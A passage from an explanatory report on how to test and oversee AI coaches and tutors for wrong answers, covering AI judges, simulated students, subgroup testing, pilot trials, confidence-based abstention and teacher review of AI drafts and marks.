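The log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so a value of 0 means a 50% chance of "yes". If a reply and a criterion are both average, with values of 0, a rater with a strictness of 0.5 will say yes 38% of the time and a rater with a strictness of −0.5 will say yes 62% of the time. Raw ratings would then differ by 24 percentage points for replies of the same quality. When raters mark some of the same replies, the model can estimate how strict each rater is and remove the difference. In this study the experts' strictness was 0.036 and −0.036, a gap of less than 2 points, so there was little difference to remove.

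When the student had supplied enough context, such as the code and the error message, the estimated chance of a "yes" was 4 to 8 points higher, depending on the criterion. All of these differences could be due to chance, since only about 5% of the questions lacked enough information. A larger effect would matter for testing, because a coach that developers test on complete, clearly worded questions may do worse with the vague ones that beginners ask.

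| Question about the reply | "Yes" from the two experts | Model's estimate for an average reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does it recognize the student's mistake? | 53% and 51% | 19% |
| Does it say where the mistake is? | 54% and 48% | 18% |
| Does it offer relevant guidance? | 41% and 39% | 50% |
| Is the guidance accurate? | 89% and 88% | 82% |
| Are the suggested next steps right? | 83% and 87% | 81% |

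Shin and colleagues conclude from the last column that recognizing and locating mistakes was hardest for the tutor. The experts' answers suggest that offering relevant guidance was harder. The adjustments can't explain the difference, because the experts were about equally strict and rated every exchange. The estimates in the last column are based on the assumption that the student gave too little information, but this lowers them by only a few points. The order of those three criteria is therefore doubtful.

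In both columns, accuracy was easier to achieve than recognizing mistakes. The tutor's guidance was accurate almost 90% of the time, but it clearly recognized the student's mistake in only about half of the exchanges. Auditors who checked only whether each statement was true would have rated this tutor highly.

Shin and colleagues also tried simple automatic measures, such as a reply's length, its readability and its similarity to the question. None correlated much above 0.3 with any of the experts' ratings, and they were almost unrelated to the accuracy of the guidance.

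### Can an AI judge replace the experts?

TutorBench has more than 15,000 criteria, too many for people to check for every new model, so Srinivasa and colleagues use an AI judge. They compared the judge with human experts on 250 conversations. Its agreement with the experts was 0.78, slightly higher than the experts' average agreement with each other (0.75).

Other comparisons are less favourable. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), AI scores for tutoring replies correlated at 0.71 with those of eight people with tutoring experience. The correlation was 0.79 for how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 for how useful it was. AI judges may also favour longer replies. The scoring instructions in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) are designed to counter this. They also include the whole conversation up to the message being scored, because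 whether a message is good depends on where it appears.

AI judges seem better at finding weak tutors than at choosing between strong ones. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) reports on a competition between AI systems that make teaching videos. The AI judge clearly separated the weak entries from the rest but gave nearly all of the best entries similar marks. Its ranking of the top ten had a correlation of −0.17 with human viewers' ranking, and it placed the winner fourth. The judge gave much the same scores when it ran again, so the disagreement was not random noise.

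AI judges can be consistent and agree with each other but still be wrong, although developers often take consistency or agreement as a sign of accuracy. Two judges built on similar models, for example, may miss the same errors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which compares possible judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, acknowledges that such comparisons cannot show whether any judge is correct. Someone still has to check a sample of the judge's verdicts against those of experts.

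Even a judge that usually agrees with experts can be useless for measuring rare errors. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) treats a judge as reliable because it was at least 80% accurate on every measure. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time about both good and bad answers, and 2% of a coach's answers contain a serious error. In 1,000 answers:

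1. There are 20 serious errors, and the judge flags 16 of them.
2. There are 980 other answers, and the judge wrongly flags 196 of them.
3. The judge therefore reports an error rate of 21.2%, more than ten times the true rate, and only 16 of its 212 flags (8%) are right.

The flags could still save the experts time. The experts would find 16 serious errors by reading the 212 flagged answers, compared with about four in a random sample of the same size. They should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, to estimate how many errors it missed.

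### Simulated learners

Audits, benchmarks and AI judges evaluate what a coach says but don't measure what trainees learn. Researchers can estimate this inexpensively by simulating trainees. They write a model of how people learn, fit it to data from earlier students and have the coach teach the simulated students.

The result of a simulation depends on the student model it uses. In several past experiments, a teaching policy (a rule for choosing what to teach next) showed no benefit despite having done well in simulation, because the researchers had simulated it with a single student model that was too favourable to it. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, proposed testing each policy under several plausible models of learning. The invented example below shows simulated students' average final test scores, out of 20.

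| How students learn in the model | Policy A | Policy B | Current teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn each skill separately | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Each skill builds on earlier ones | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| They forget quickly between sessions | 10 | 12 | 11 |

A developer who used only the first model would choose policy A. Policy B looks better in the full matrix because it beats current teaching under all three models, while A does so under only one. If no policy wins in every row, the developer learns which assumption about students matters most and can collect data on it before running a trial.

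The matrix cannot protect against a mistake that all the models share. Doroudi and colleagues later used one to choose a simple adaptive policy that several models predicted would beat the alternative, but they found no significant difference between the two with real students. The likely reasons they found were that the new students were quite different from those whose data they had used to fit the models, and that the problems came in a different order.

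A test of how a coach's errors affect students should also include simulated students that react differently to wrong advice. One might ignore it, another might lose a little time, and a third might adopt it as a rule after seeing it three times. If a coach does well only when simulated students ignore its mistakes, its developer should find out whether real students ignore them too.

Developers can also ask a language model to play the student. This is easy to set up and produces a conversation instead of a number, but it is informative only if the model behaves like a student. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do, using about 1,900 conversations between human tutors and middle-school pupils on the mathematics platform Eedi. They stopped each conversation before a pupil's turn, had a model write the pupil's next message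 and compared it with the real one.

When the pupil had made an error, models told to act like a student made the same error only 1 to 3% of the time. Smaller models trained on real conversations did so 5 to 8% of the time. One model was also given a summary of the pupil's behaviour in that conversation, and it still reproduced only 19% of the errors.

No model could reach 100%, because pupils are partly unpredictable, and the highest possible score is unknown. But the models that were only given instructions also answered correctly too often, asked for information too often and wrote too much (about 11 words per message with one method, compared with 4 for real pupils). *StudentSim* (2026) describes a likely cause, the "competence paradox", in which a model that knows the subject has difficulty acting like someone who does not. Teachers in other research found simulated students too attentive,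 too articulate and emotionally flat.

A simulated student who already knows that the coach is wrong may recover from an error that would mislead a real beginner, so the test would make the coach look safer than it is. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation needs an explicit account of what the learner knows and how that changes. Even then, a simulated student that is valid for one purpose may not be valid for another, as *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) points out. Simulated students can help developers find out whether a coach gives away answers under pressure or loses track of a long conversation, but they are not yet good evidence of how much a real trainee would learn.

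### Tests by subgroup

A coach can perform acceptably on average and still fail one group of trainees. Existing methods can detect this if the test includes enough cases from each group and counts false acceptances and false rejections separately. Suppose a coach grades 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from each of two groups. In the first group, it rejects 5 correct answers and accepts 15 incorrect ones. In the second, it rejects 15 correct answers and accepts 5 incorrect ones. The coach is 90% accurate for both groups, but it confirms more mistakes in the first and denies more credit for correct work in the second.

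*Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh and colleagues, 2023) examined an AI system that rates surgeons' skill from videos of robot-assisted operations at three hospitals in the United States and Europe. The system sometimes rated skilled work as unskilled (underskilling) and sometimes did the reverse (overskilling). Both errors were more common for some groups of surgeons than for others. The researchers then trained the system to pick out the parts of a video that human experts had considered important for the rating. This reduced both kinds of bias and made the ratings more accurate. The results were similar for medical students in training.

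Testers need many cases to measure error rates for particular groups of trainees. If 30 of the 300 answers in an audit come from second-language speakers and none contains a serious error, the true rate of serious errors for that group could still be almost 10%. Finding differences between groups takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a coach rejects 15% of one group's correct answers and 10% of another's, testers would need about 680 correct answers from each group.

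Testers need fewer cases if they use matched pairs of answers that differ only in phrasing, as Kamalov and colleagues did. But answers reworded to represent another group of trainees may not resemble what those trainees would write, and the method cannot show whether one group is more likely to believe the coach's errors. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that simulated students may also represent some demographic groups badly, and they recommend testing educational AI tools with real students before widespread use.

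### A pilot with people

A pilot costs the most, but it is the only one of these tests that measures what people learn from the coach. A full pilot randomly assigns trainees to three groups. One practises with the version of the AI coach intended for release, another gets feedback on the same work from a human coach, and a third uses a version of the AI coach with deliberately added errors. The third group is separate because the added errors would make the comparison with the human coach unfair.

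The pilot could run as follows:

1. All trainees take a test of the skills that the coach teaches and of some related skills that it does not.
2. They practise for several weeks. In the third group, the coach gives wrong advice on two of eight topics, which the researchers choose at random for each person.
3. A week after the last session, everyone takes a retention test and a transfer test without any help. The markers do not know who was in which group.
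4. The researchers test the untaught skills again and measure the final result of the work, such as a complete data analysis.
5. They correct the seeded errors and check some weeks later that the corrections have lasted.

The seeded errors should resemble the serious ones that auditors found in the coach's real answers. Suppose 12% of the people who received wrong advice on a topic give the coach's wrong answer in the retention test, compared with 4% of those who received correct advice. The wrong advice then taught the error to about 8% of those who received it. If auditors find such errors in 1% of the coach's answers, it would make about 1,000 of them in 100,000 answers, and trainees would learn the error in about 80 of those cases.

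That figure may be too low. Trainees must consent to the experiment, and people who know they may get false advice will probably check it more carefully than ordinary users do. The researchers can limit this effect by telling everyone that any coach, human or AI, may sometimes be wrong.

When comparing the AI with the human coach, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss in learning they would accept, then try to rule out anything larger. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a pilot with 30 trainees in each group could produce it even if the AI's trainees had learned half a standard deviation less. Ruling out a loss of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 310 trainees in each group, assuming the coaches are equally good, an 80% chance of success and a one-sided 5% threshold. The researchers should also have the human coach's comments audited on the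 same severity scale, without telling the auditors who wrote them.

The tests of untaught skills are meant to catch side effects, such as the slower hand movements of students who trained with the Virtual Operative Assistant. A statistics coach that drills calculations might make students worse at choosing a method or noticing an implausible result. Researchers should specify a few such skills beforehand, because if they measured dozens, some would appear to get worse by chance.

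A pilot also needs rules for stopping early. One dangerous answer might be enough to stop a pilot of a medical coach. For serious errors, the researchers can set a limit. Suppose they would accept one serious error in 1,000 answers, and experts read 2,000 of the unaltered coach's answers during the pilot. The researchers would expect two serious errors at that rate, and might decide to stop at six. A coach with the acceptable error rate would reach six less than 2% of the time, while one with five times that rate would reach it about 93% of the time.

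Rules based on trainees' test scores need more care, because each check of the results adds another chance of a false alarm. If researchers check five times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. They can use a stricter threshold at each check, but when checking whether the coach is doing harm, they may reasonably accept more false alarms.

The timing of the corrections must balance protecting trainees against finding out whether a false lesson lasts. The researchers could randomly choose one of each person's two errors to correct at the end of the session, and correct the other after the test. This would also show whether prompt correction stops a false lesson from taking hold, which earlier experiments have not settled. Each trainee should learn which advice was false and why, then solve a new problem on that topic without help, because simply being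 told that the coach was wrong may not be enough. Anyone who still makes the coach's mistake at the final check needs further teaching before the pilot ends.

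## Which design choices limit the damage of a wrong answer?

A coach that passes every test before release will still give some wrong answers. Its designers can limit the damage by changing how it words its answers, checking answers before trainees see them, withholding doubtful ones, or restricting when and how trainees use it. Each safeguard has a drawback, often that trainees lose some correct help.

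### Warnings and shorter answers

The easiest change is to have the coach state that it could be wrong. In a 2026 experiment, Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

One likely reason is that a warning on every answer doesn't help learners identify the wrong ones. Suppose 7% of a coach's answers are wrong. A learner who responds to the warning by ignoring one answer in five at random avoids 14 of the 70 wrong answers in every 1,000, but also loses 186 right ones. The warning works better than this only if it prompts learners to check answers and they can tell right ones from wrong ones.

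A selective warning would be more useful. Suppose 70 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the warning appears on 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Then 135 answers carry a warning, and 42 of them (31%) are wrong. Of the 865 without a warning, only 28 (3%) are wrong, so learners know which answers to check most carefully. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible and that learners need to stay engaged in learning even when they use the chatbot less.

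They also tested a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners became better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not consult other sources more often. This makes sense if shorter answers make faulty reasoning easier to spot, since learners can see it in the answer itself, while they usually have to check a factual claim against another source.

Shorter answers are not necessarily more accurate. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found that four language models, all now old, were more uncertain when they gave longer responses. Unusual length may therefore be a weak sign of error, and telling the model to be brief could hide that sign without correcting the error.

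### Checking answers before trainees see them

Teachers can prepare the coach for each exercise. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes a tutor that Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues built on GPT. They wrote instructions for each lesson, added course content and vetted the feedback in advance. In autumn 2023, 194 students took one lesson at home with the tutor and another in class with an instructor; half took the tutor's lesson first. Test scores averaged 4.4 after the tutor's lesson and 3.6 after the class, and students gained about twice as much from the tutor.

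The trial compared the tutor with a class, not with an unprepared chatbot, so it cannot show how many errors the preparation prevented. Students could also work at their own pace at home, which the researchers consider one of the tutor's advantages. Even with the lecturers' model solutions, GPT-4 made errors in 7% of its comments in the Munich exam.

For questions that no teacher has prepared, a program can search the course materials and add relevant passages to the model's input (retrieval). This can supply the course's own definitions and notation, but the program may find the wrong passage, or the model may misinterpret the right one. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) mentions earlier research in which ChatGPT still made errors when given passages from a textbook.

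Ordinary software can handle the parts of the work that have exact rules. In the fencing experiment by Asher and colleagues, a program marked each equation by testing numerically whether it described the same line as the correct one, so it accepted any equivalent form. A similar check that allowed for rounding would have accepted the 0.3021 euro that GPT-4 rejected in Munich. But such software cannot choose the method, and wrong methods accounted for most of GPT-4's mistakes in the Turkish trial.

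Another check is to generate several answers and keep the most common one. Pardos and Bhandari tried this in the early months of ChatGPT. They planned to use its worked solutions to 75 textbook problems as hints, but about 32% were wrong. They then generated ten solutions to each problem, grouped them by final answer and kept the largest group, breaking ties at random.

| Subject | Wrong with one solution | Wrong after a vote among ten |
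|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

Voting works well against random errors but badly against systematic ones. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer when it gets a question wrong. If it is wrong 20% of the time, a vote among ten answers cuts the error rate to about 2%. If it is wrong 70% of the time, the vote raises the error rate to about 90%. Voting therefore makes a coach more accurate on average but makes some of the remaining errors more systematic. It also takes ten times as much computing and is hard to apply to open-ended advice, where no two answers are alike.

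When a coach uses a fixed set of problems, people can check every hint beforehand. This took Pardos and Bhandari an average of 38 seconds per hint, or about ten hours for 1,000 hints. They gave the AI hints that passed to online participants, whose scores rose by 17 percentage points, compared with 12 for participants with hints from human tutors and 2 for those with no hints. The difference between the two kinds of hints could be due to chance. Participants never saw the faulty hints, so the result shows that AI help can teach once someone has removed the errors. The study did not test whether learners can cope with an error rate of 32%.

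### Withholding doubtful answers

A coach can also abstain when its confidence is below a cut-off, sending the trainee to a teacher or textbook instead of answering. The invented figures below describe 1,000 answers, 900 of them right.

| Confidence score | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 485 | 15 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 270 | 30 |
| Below 0.7 | 145 | 55 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, the coach gives 800 answers, and 45 of them (5.6%) are wrong. It avoids 55 errors but withholds 145 right answers, or between two and three for each error. With a cut-off of 0.9, it gives 500 answers, and 15 of them (3%) are wrong. This avoids another 30 errors but withholds another 270 right answers, or nine for each error. The stricter cut-off is worth using only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a missing right one. The team coach's threshold for speaking involves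 a similar trade-off.

Designers can use answers that people have already checked to choose the cut-off. One method, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), measures the error rate at each possible cut-off, calculates an upper confidence limit for that rate, and picks the most lenient cut-off whose limit is within the target. In the example, 15 errors in 500 answers give an upper limit of about 4.6% at 95% confidence, so the stricter cut-off would meet a target of 5% but not one of 4%. The guarantee applies only while trainees' questions resemble the checked ones, and it covers the average error rate, not the rate for each topic or group of trainees.

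An AI coach that marks work could require more confidence to mark an answer right than to mark it wrong, because trainees rarely question a mark of "right".

### Does confidence match accuracy?

All of this depends on a confidence score that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* with seven openly downloadable models that marked students' answers in chemistry, electronics and general science. The models were right about 70 to 78% of the time, yet 86% of their confidence scores were above 0.8. A cut-off at 0.5 would have withheld almost none of their marks.

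Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated model, confidence scores were poor at separating right grades from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong grade, the right one had the higher confidence about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When errors were limited to 5% of released grades, the most any model could release was 19.5% of its grades, achieved by Llama 3.3 70B on short science answers.

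The researchers also asked each model for the same grade five times and used agreement among the five as the confidence score. All five grades agreed in 89.5% of cases. Given the models' overall accuracy, more than one in ten of these unanimous grades must have been wrong, even if every split vote also produced a wrong grade. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a grade is correct when a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

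Confidence scores can improve when people have already marked some answers to the same questions. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, used a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, to grade 4,562 short science answers. They combined the model's stated confidence, its internal probabilities and its agreement across repeated runs with a measure of ambiguity, based on how often human markers had given different verdicts within groups of similar answers. They trained the combined score on a tenth of the answers, about 460.

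Without a cut-off, the model was right 70.4% of the time. When it withheld the 40% of grades with the lowest scores, its accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%. For every 1,000 answers, this would withhold about 236 wrong grades and 164 right ones. On answers from the same collection, the larger models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested could release only 31% of grades on average at that accuracy, using stated confidence alone. The two studies did not use exactly the same answers, but the gap suggests that a few hundred human marks can help more than a larger model. A new course cannot start with this safeguard, because it needs those marks first.

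Even with a trained confidence score, raising the accuracy target above 90% quickly increases the number of right answers withheld. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a model could release 85.5% of its answers at 90% accuracy, 61.9% at 95% and 38.4% at 97%. Moving from 95% to 97% would avoid about 19 more errors per 1,000 answers but withhold about 216 more right answers, or 11 for each error avoided.

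Newer and more capable models do not necessarily report their confidence more usefully. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on an unusual task, judging the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence also differed greatly between models, so a confidence score depended more on which model answered than on whether the answer was right. The usual training of chatbots may be partly responsible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were worse calibrated than the base models they came from.

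Developers can also train a model to decline questions it cannot answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent benefit of such training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to decline. Anyone choosing a coach for its ability to decline should therefore check which answers it withholds as well as how accurate the rest are.

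### Limits on how trainees use the coach

A hint gives the trainee less to copy than a full answer does. *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving* (Wang, Arens and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry tutor called STEPS, which helps students plan how to solve a problem but does not reveal the solution. If such a tutor suggests a wrong plan, the students still have to carry it out and may notice when it fails.

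Hints can be wrong as often as answers, though. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) checked the facts in AI tutors' replies to pupils' math work. GPT-5's replies were accurate 96% of the time but often gave away the full solution. Replies from SocraticLM, a model built for tutoring, were accurate only about half the time, and even that figure was partly due to generic questions too vague to be wrong. A designer who rewards a coach only for avoiding errors may end up with one that mostly asks such questions.

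Students may also ignore a chatbot's guidance. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, which analysed 9,490 chats, found that students in real courses took up this guidance much less than is assumed in benchmarks. Many rephrased their question or asked for the answer directly. The researchers argue that this does not always harm learning, since students have different goals, but it means that a limit on answers works only if students cannot easily get around it.

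Asking for the trainee's own answer first gives them a reason to check the coach's advice if the two conflict. This can help against wrong recommendations and false rejections, but not against false acceptances. The experiment with medical students in Wuhan showed that asking first does not fully protect trainees against wrong advice.

Asher and colleagues' tutor stepped in only after participants had made an attempt. Those in the group that answered the tutor's questions corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating than the other groups did, even though it was longer. But every group had to make an attempt first, so the experiment shows what to do after an attempt but doesn't measure how much the attempt itself helps. It also gives little evidence of how people handle wrong advice, because the tutor had the correct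 equations.

Another option is to teach the basics before introducing the coach, as Li suggested after the experiment with planned errors. The Harvard team instead used their tutor to introduce new material, with good results. The two positions are compatible, because the Harvard tutor followed prepared lessons, while Li's chatbot made errors on purpose. Neither study varied when students got access, but the sensible rule for now is that a coach with vetted material can come first, while a general chatbot should wait until students know enough to question it. Waiting leaves beginners, who need the most help, with none from the coach.

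Gradually withdrawing feedback addresses the dependence that the guidance hypothesis predicts, and it also exposes trainees to fewer errors. With an error rate of 7%, a trainee who receives 30 comments will see about two faulty ones, while a trainee who receives ten will probably see one at most. Withdrawing feedback does not correct a false rule that a trainee has already learned, so designers should check what trainees do in the unaided rounds and reintroduce correct feedback if a mistake keeps appearing.

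### Does training the users help?

These safeguards would matter less if trainees could learn to catch the mistakes themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the output critically. In summer 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult their usual sources and recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

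Three physicians scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the planted errors caused the entire loss, scores on the affected cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT at all. If the others were unaffected, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each affected case.

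The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors safe from wrong advice, even when using the AI was optional. The training may still have helped, because the trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done worse. The trial tested the AI as a decision aid and did not measure what the doctors learned.

Training may still help people benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which AI support seemed to help physicians more when it came with AI literacy training. This is compatible with the Pakistani result, since a more skilful user can gain more from an AI's right answers and still be misled by its wrong ones.

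A course on AI may also be too general, because finding a mistake takes knowledge of the subject and practice at looking for errors in it. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes a programming tutor, AlgoGPT, that provides such practice. In one mode, students write the code and the tutor asks guiding questions. In the other, students give instructions and the tutor deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes or missing logic for them to review. Code suits this approach because students can run it and see it fail. In a subject where students can't test the answer this way, the tutor would have to reveal every planted mistake they missed, or they could learn the mistakes as correct.

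## Do instructors and monitoring catch the remaining errors?

Trainees miss many of an AI coach's mistakes, so other people have to look for them too. An instructor can approve each message before the trainee sees it, teach in person with the help of the AI's analysis, or check the AI's work afterwards. Monitoring, the continued checking of a coach already in use, can catch errors that the instructor misses.

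### Approving every message

In the UK trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, teachers checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools that used the mathematics platform Eedi. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help, which was a prewritten hint about the mistake for 91 pupils and a live chat for the other 74. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, with a human tutor supervising. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, could send LearnLM's draft, edit it or replace it.

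LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and the tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged. Of their 926 edits, 44% adjusted the pace, usually to let a pupil who had found the answer move on instead of answering another question. About a third made the message clearer or more accurate, and a fifth changed its tone.

Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* reports that only 0.1% of the messages contained factual errors. The true rate could be higher, because after the trial tutors searched for errors only among the 926 drafts they had changed. They found five, and the researchers divided this by all 3,617 drafts. Nobody rechecked the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved, although any errors in them went straight to pupils. If 1% of those drafts were wrong, 27 errors would have reached pupils and the overall rate would have been about 0.9%.

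A tiny edit can correct a real mistake. In a question to a pupil, one draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. According to the trial's summary, tutors approved 76.4% of drafts with "zero or minimal edits", and this correction counts as minimal because it changed a single character.

The pupils who had live help did much better immediately afterwards than those who had hints. The table shows the estimated share who succeeded, adjusted for earlier performance.

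| Help after a mistake | Same question, second try | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors in the last column is uncertain, with a 95% range from −1.4 to 12.4. Pupils also answered that question on the same day, so the result does not show what they remembered later. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI teaching was largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

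The UK trial cannot show how reliable AI is without supervision, because no pupil received unsupervised messages and tutors changed a quarter of the drafts. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* nevertheless concludes from the trial that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". A larger trial, described in Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), may not settle the question either. It is planned for about 1,200 pupils and ends with an independent mathematics test, but human tutors supervise the AI in both of its AI groups. Measuring what supervision adds would require another group that uses the AI without it.

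### The cost of approval

When tutors must approve every message, the AI saves them less work than its high approval rate suggests. After the UK trial, six of the tutors took part in a simulation in which others played pupils and kept opening new chats until the tutors could no longer cope. With LearnLM, each tutor could handle 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3, but the average chat took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9. The researchers estimate that a tutor could complete 41 sessions an hour with LearnLM and 35 without it, a gain of 16%. The cost per session fell from about £1.00 to £0.86, and more than 99% of that was still the tutor's time.

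If each session needs eight drafts, a tutor handling 41 sessions an hour has about 11 seconds to read the pupil's message, judge the draft and fix it. At the rate of five errors in 3,617 drafts, the tutor would see a mistake only about once every two hours, and may begin to approve drafts out of habit. A school could have tutors approve every message only during a new AI coach's first weeks and on topics where an error could be dangerous, and review a sample of the other messages.

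### Teaching with the AI's analysis

An instructor can also do the teaching while the AI watches for mistakes. Langreo (2026), in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, reports that the human tutor's involvement seems to be a key factor in how well AI-assisted tutoring works. The McGill group tested this in simulated brain-tumour surgery, using its newer, real-time tutor.

Giglio and colleagues randomly divided medical students into three groups, and 87 completed the trial. In one group, the AI spoke to the student whenever it detected an error. In another, it alerted a neurosurgical resident, a doctor training to be a neurosurgeon, who read out the AI's exact words. In the third, a resident received the same alerts but explained the problem in their own words. Students had this help during four practice operations, then did one more practice operation and a realistic one without it. The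 AI scored every operation on the research team's usual scale from −1 to 1.

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance*, Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues later counted the instructions. Each instruction followed an error that the AI had detected, so fewer instructions suggest fewer errors.

| Who spoke to the student | Instructions per student | Score on the realistic operation |
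|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49 | −0.35 |
| A resident using the AI's words | 41 | −0.32 |
| A resident using their own words | 26 | −0.14 |

Students whose instructor spoke freely scored significantly higher on the realistic operation than students in either of the other groups. The AI's fixed phrases may be part of the reason. "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance" identifies a problem but not how to solve it, whereas a resident watching the student can explain which movement caused the bleeding.

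A single resident taught everyone in the most successful group, so that resident's teaching skill may explain part of the gain. In the last practice operation, which students did without help, the groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, though the freely taught students had lower risks of bleeding and injury than those taught by the AI. The freely taught students also reported more frustration and similar feelings after the session, and found the work more demanding.

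The trial shows that a person can make an AI's feedback more useful, but not that the person catches its errors. The residents gave instructions only when the AI detected a mistake, so they could not make up for mistakes it missed. The researchers also did not plant any false alerts for them to catch. Apart from one instruction to press harder with the forceps, the AI's phrases all steer students towards less force, less distance or less damage. Neither analysis measured how much tumour the students removed, so it is unclear whether a human teacher prevents the slow, overcautious work that the group's original tutor seems to have encouraged.

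### Checking marks afterwards

Teachers often see an AI's mark before it counts and can change it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how well 1,339 teachers in Greece do this. Each teacher saw one exercise from their subject, marked 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI.

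The mark was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were right and the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, one answer was right and the work deserved a 2. The teachers had a list of which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. The table shows how far their own marks were from the fair one on average.

| Mark shown | Fair mark | Distance when "a colleague" gave it | Distance when "an AI" gave it |
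|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they believed an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated this effect at 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance when the mark was labelled as a colleague's. For the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference. A combined analysis confirmed that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

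The table also shows a problem unrelated to the label. Teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the original mark was too lenient, perhaps because many are reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10. A lenient mark is much like a false acceptance, which trainees also seldom question, so teacher review may be weakest on the errors that most need it.

The extra deference to a harsh AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. But teachers rated even the harsh AI as less able than a human colleague, so this can only partly explain the extra deference.

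Teachers could miss more errors in real marking than in the experiment, because they rarely have a list of which answers are right and they work through piles of scripts under time pressure. However, they may also learn over time which mistakes an AI tends to make, which could help them catch more errors than they would in a single exercise.

### What reviewers need

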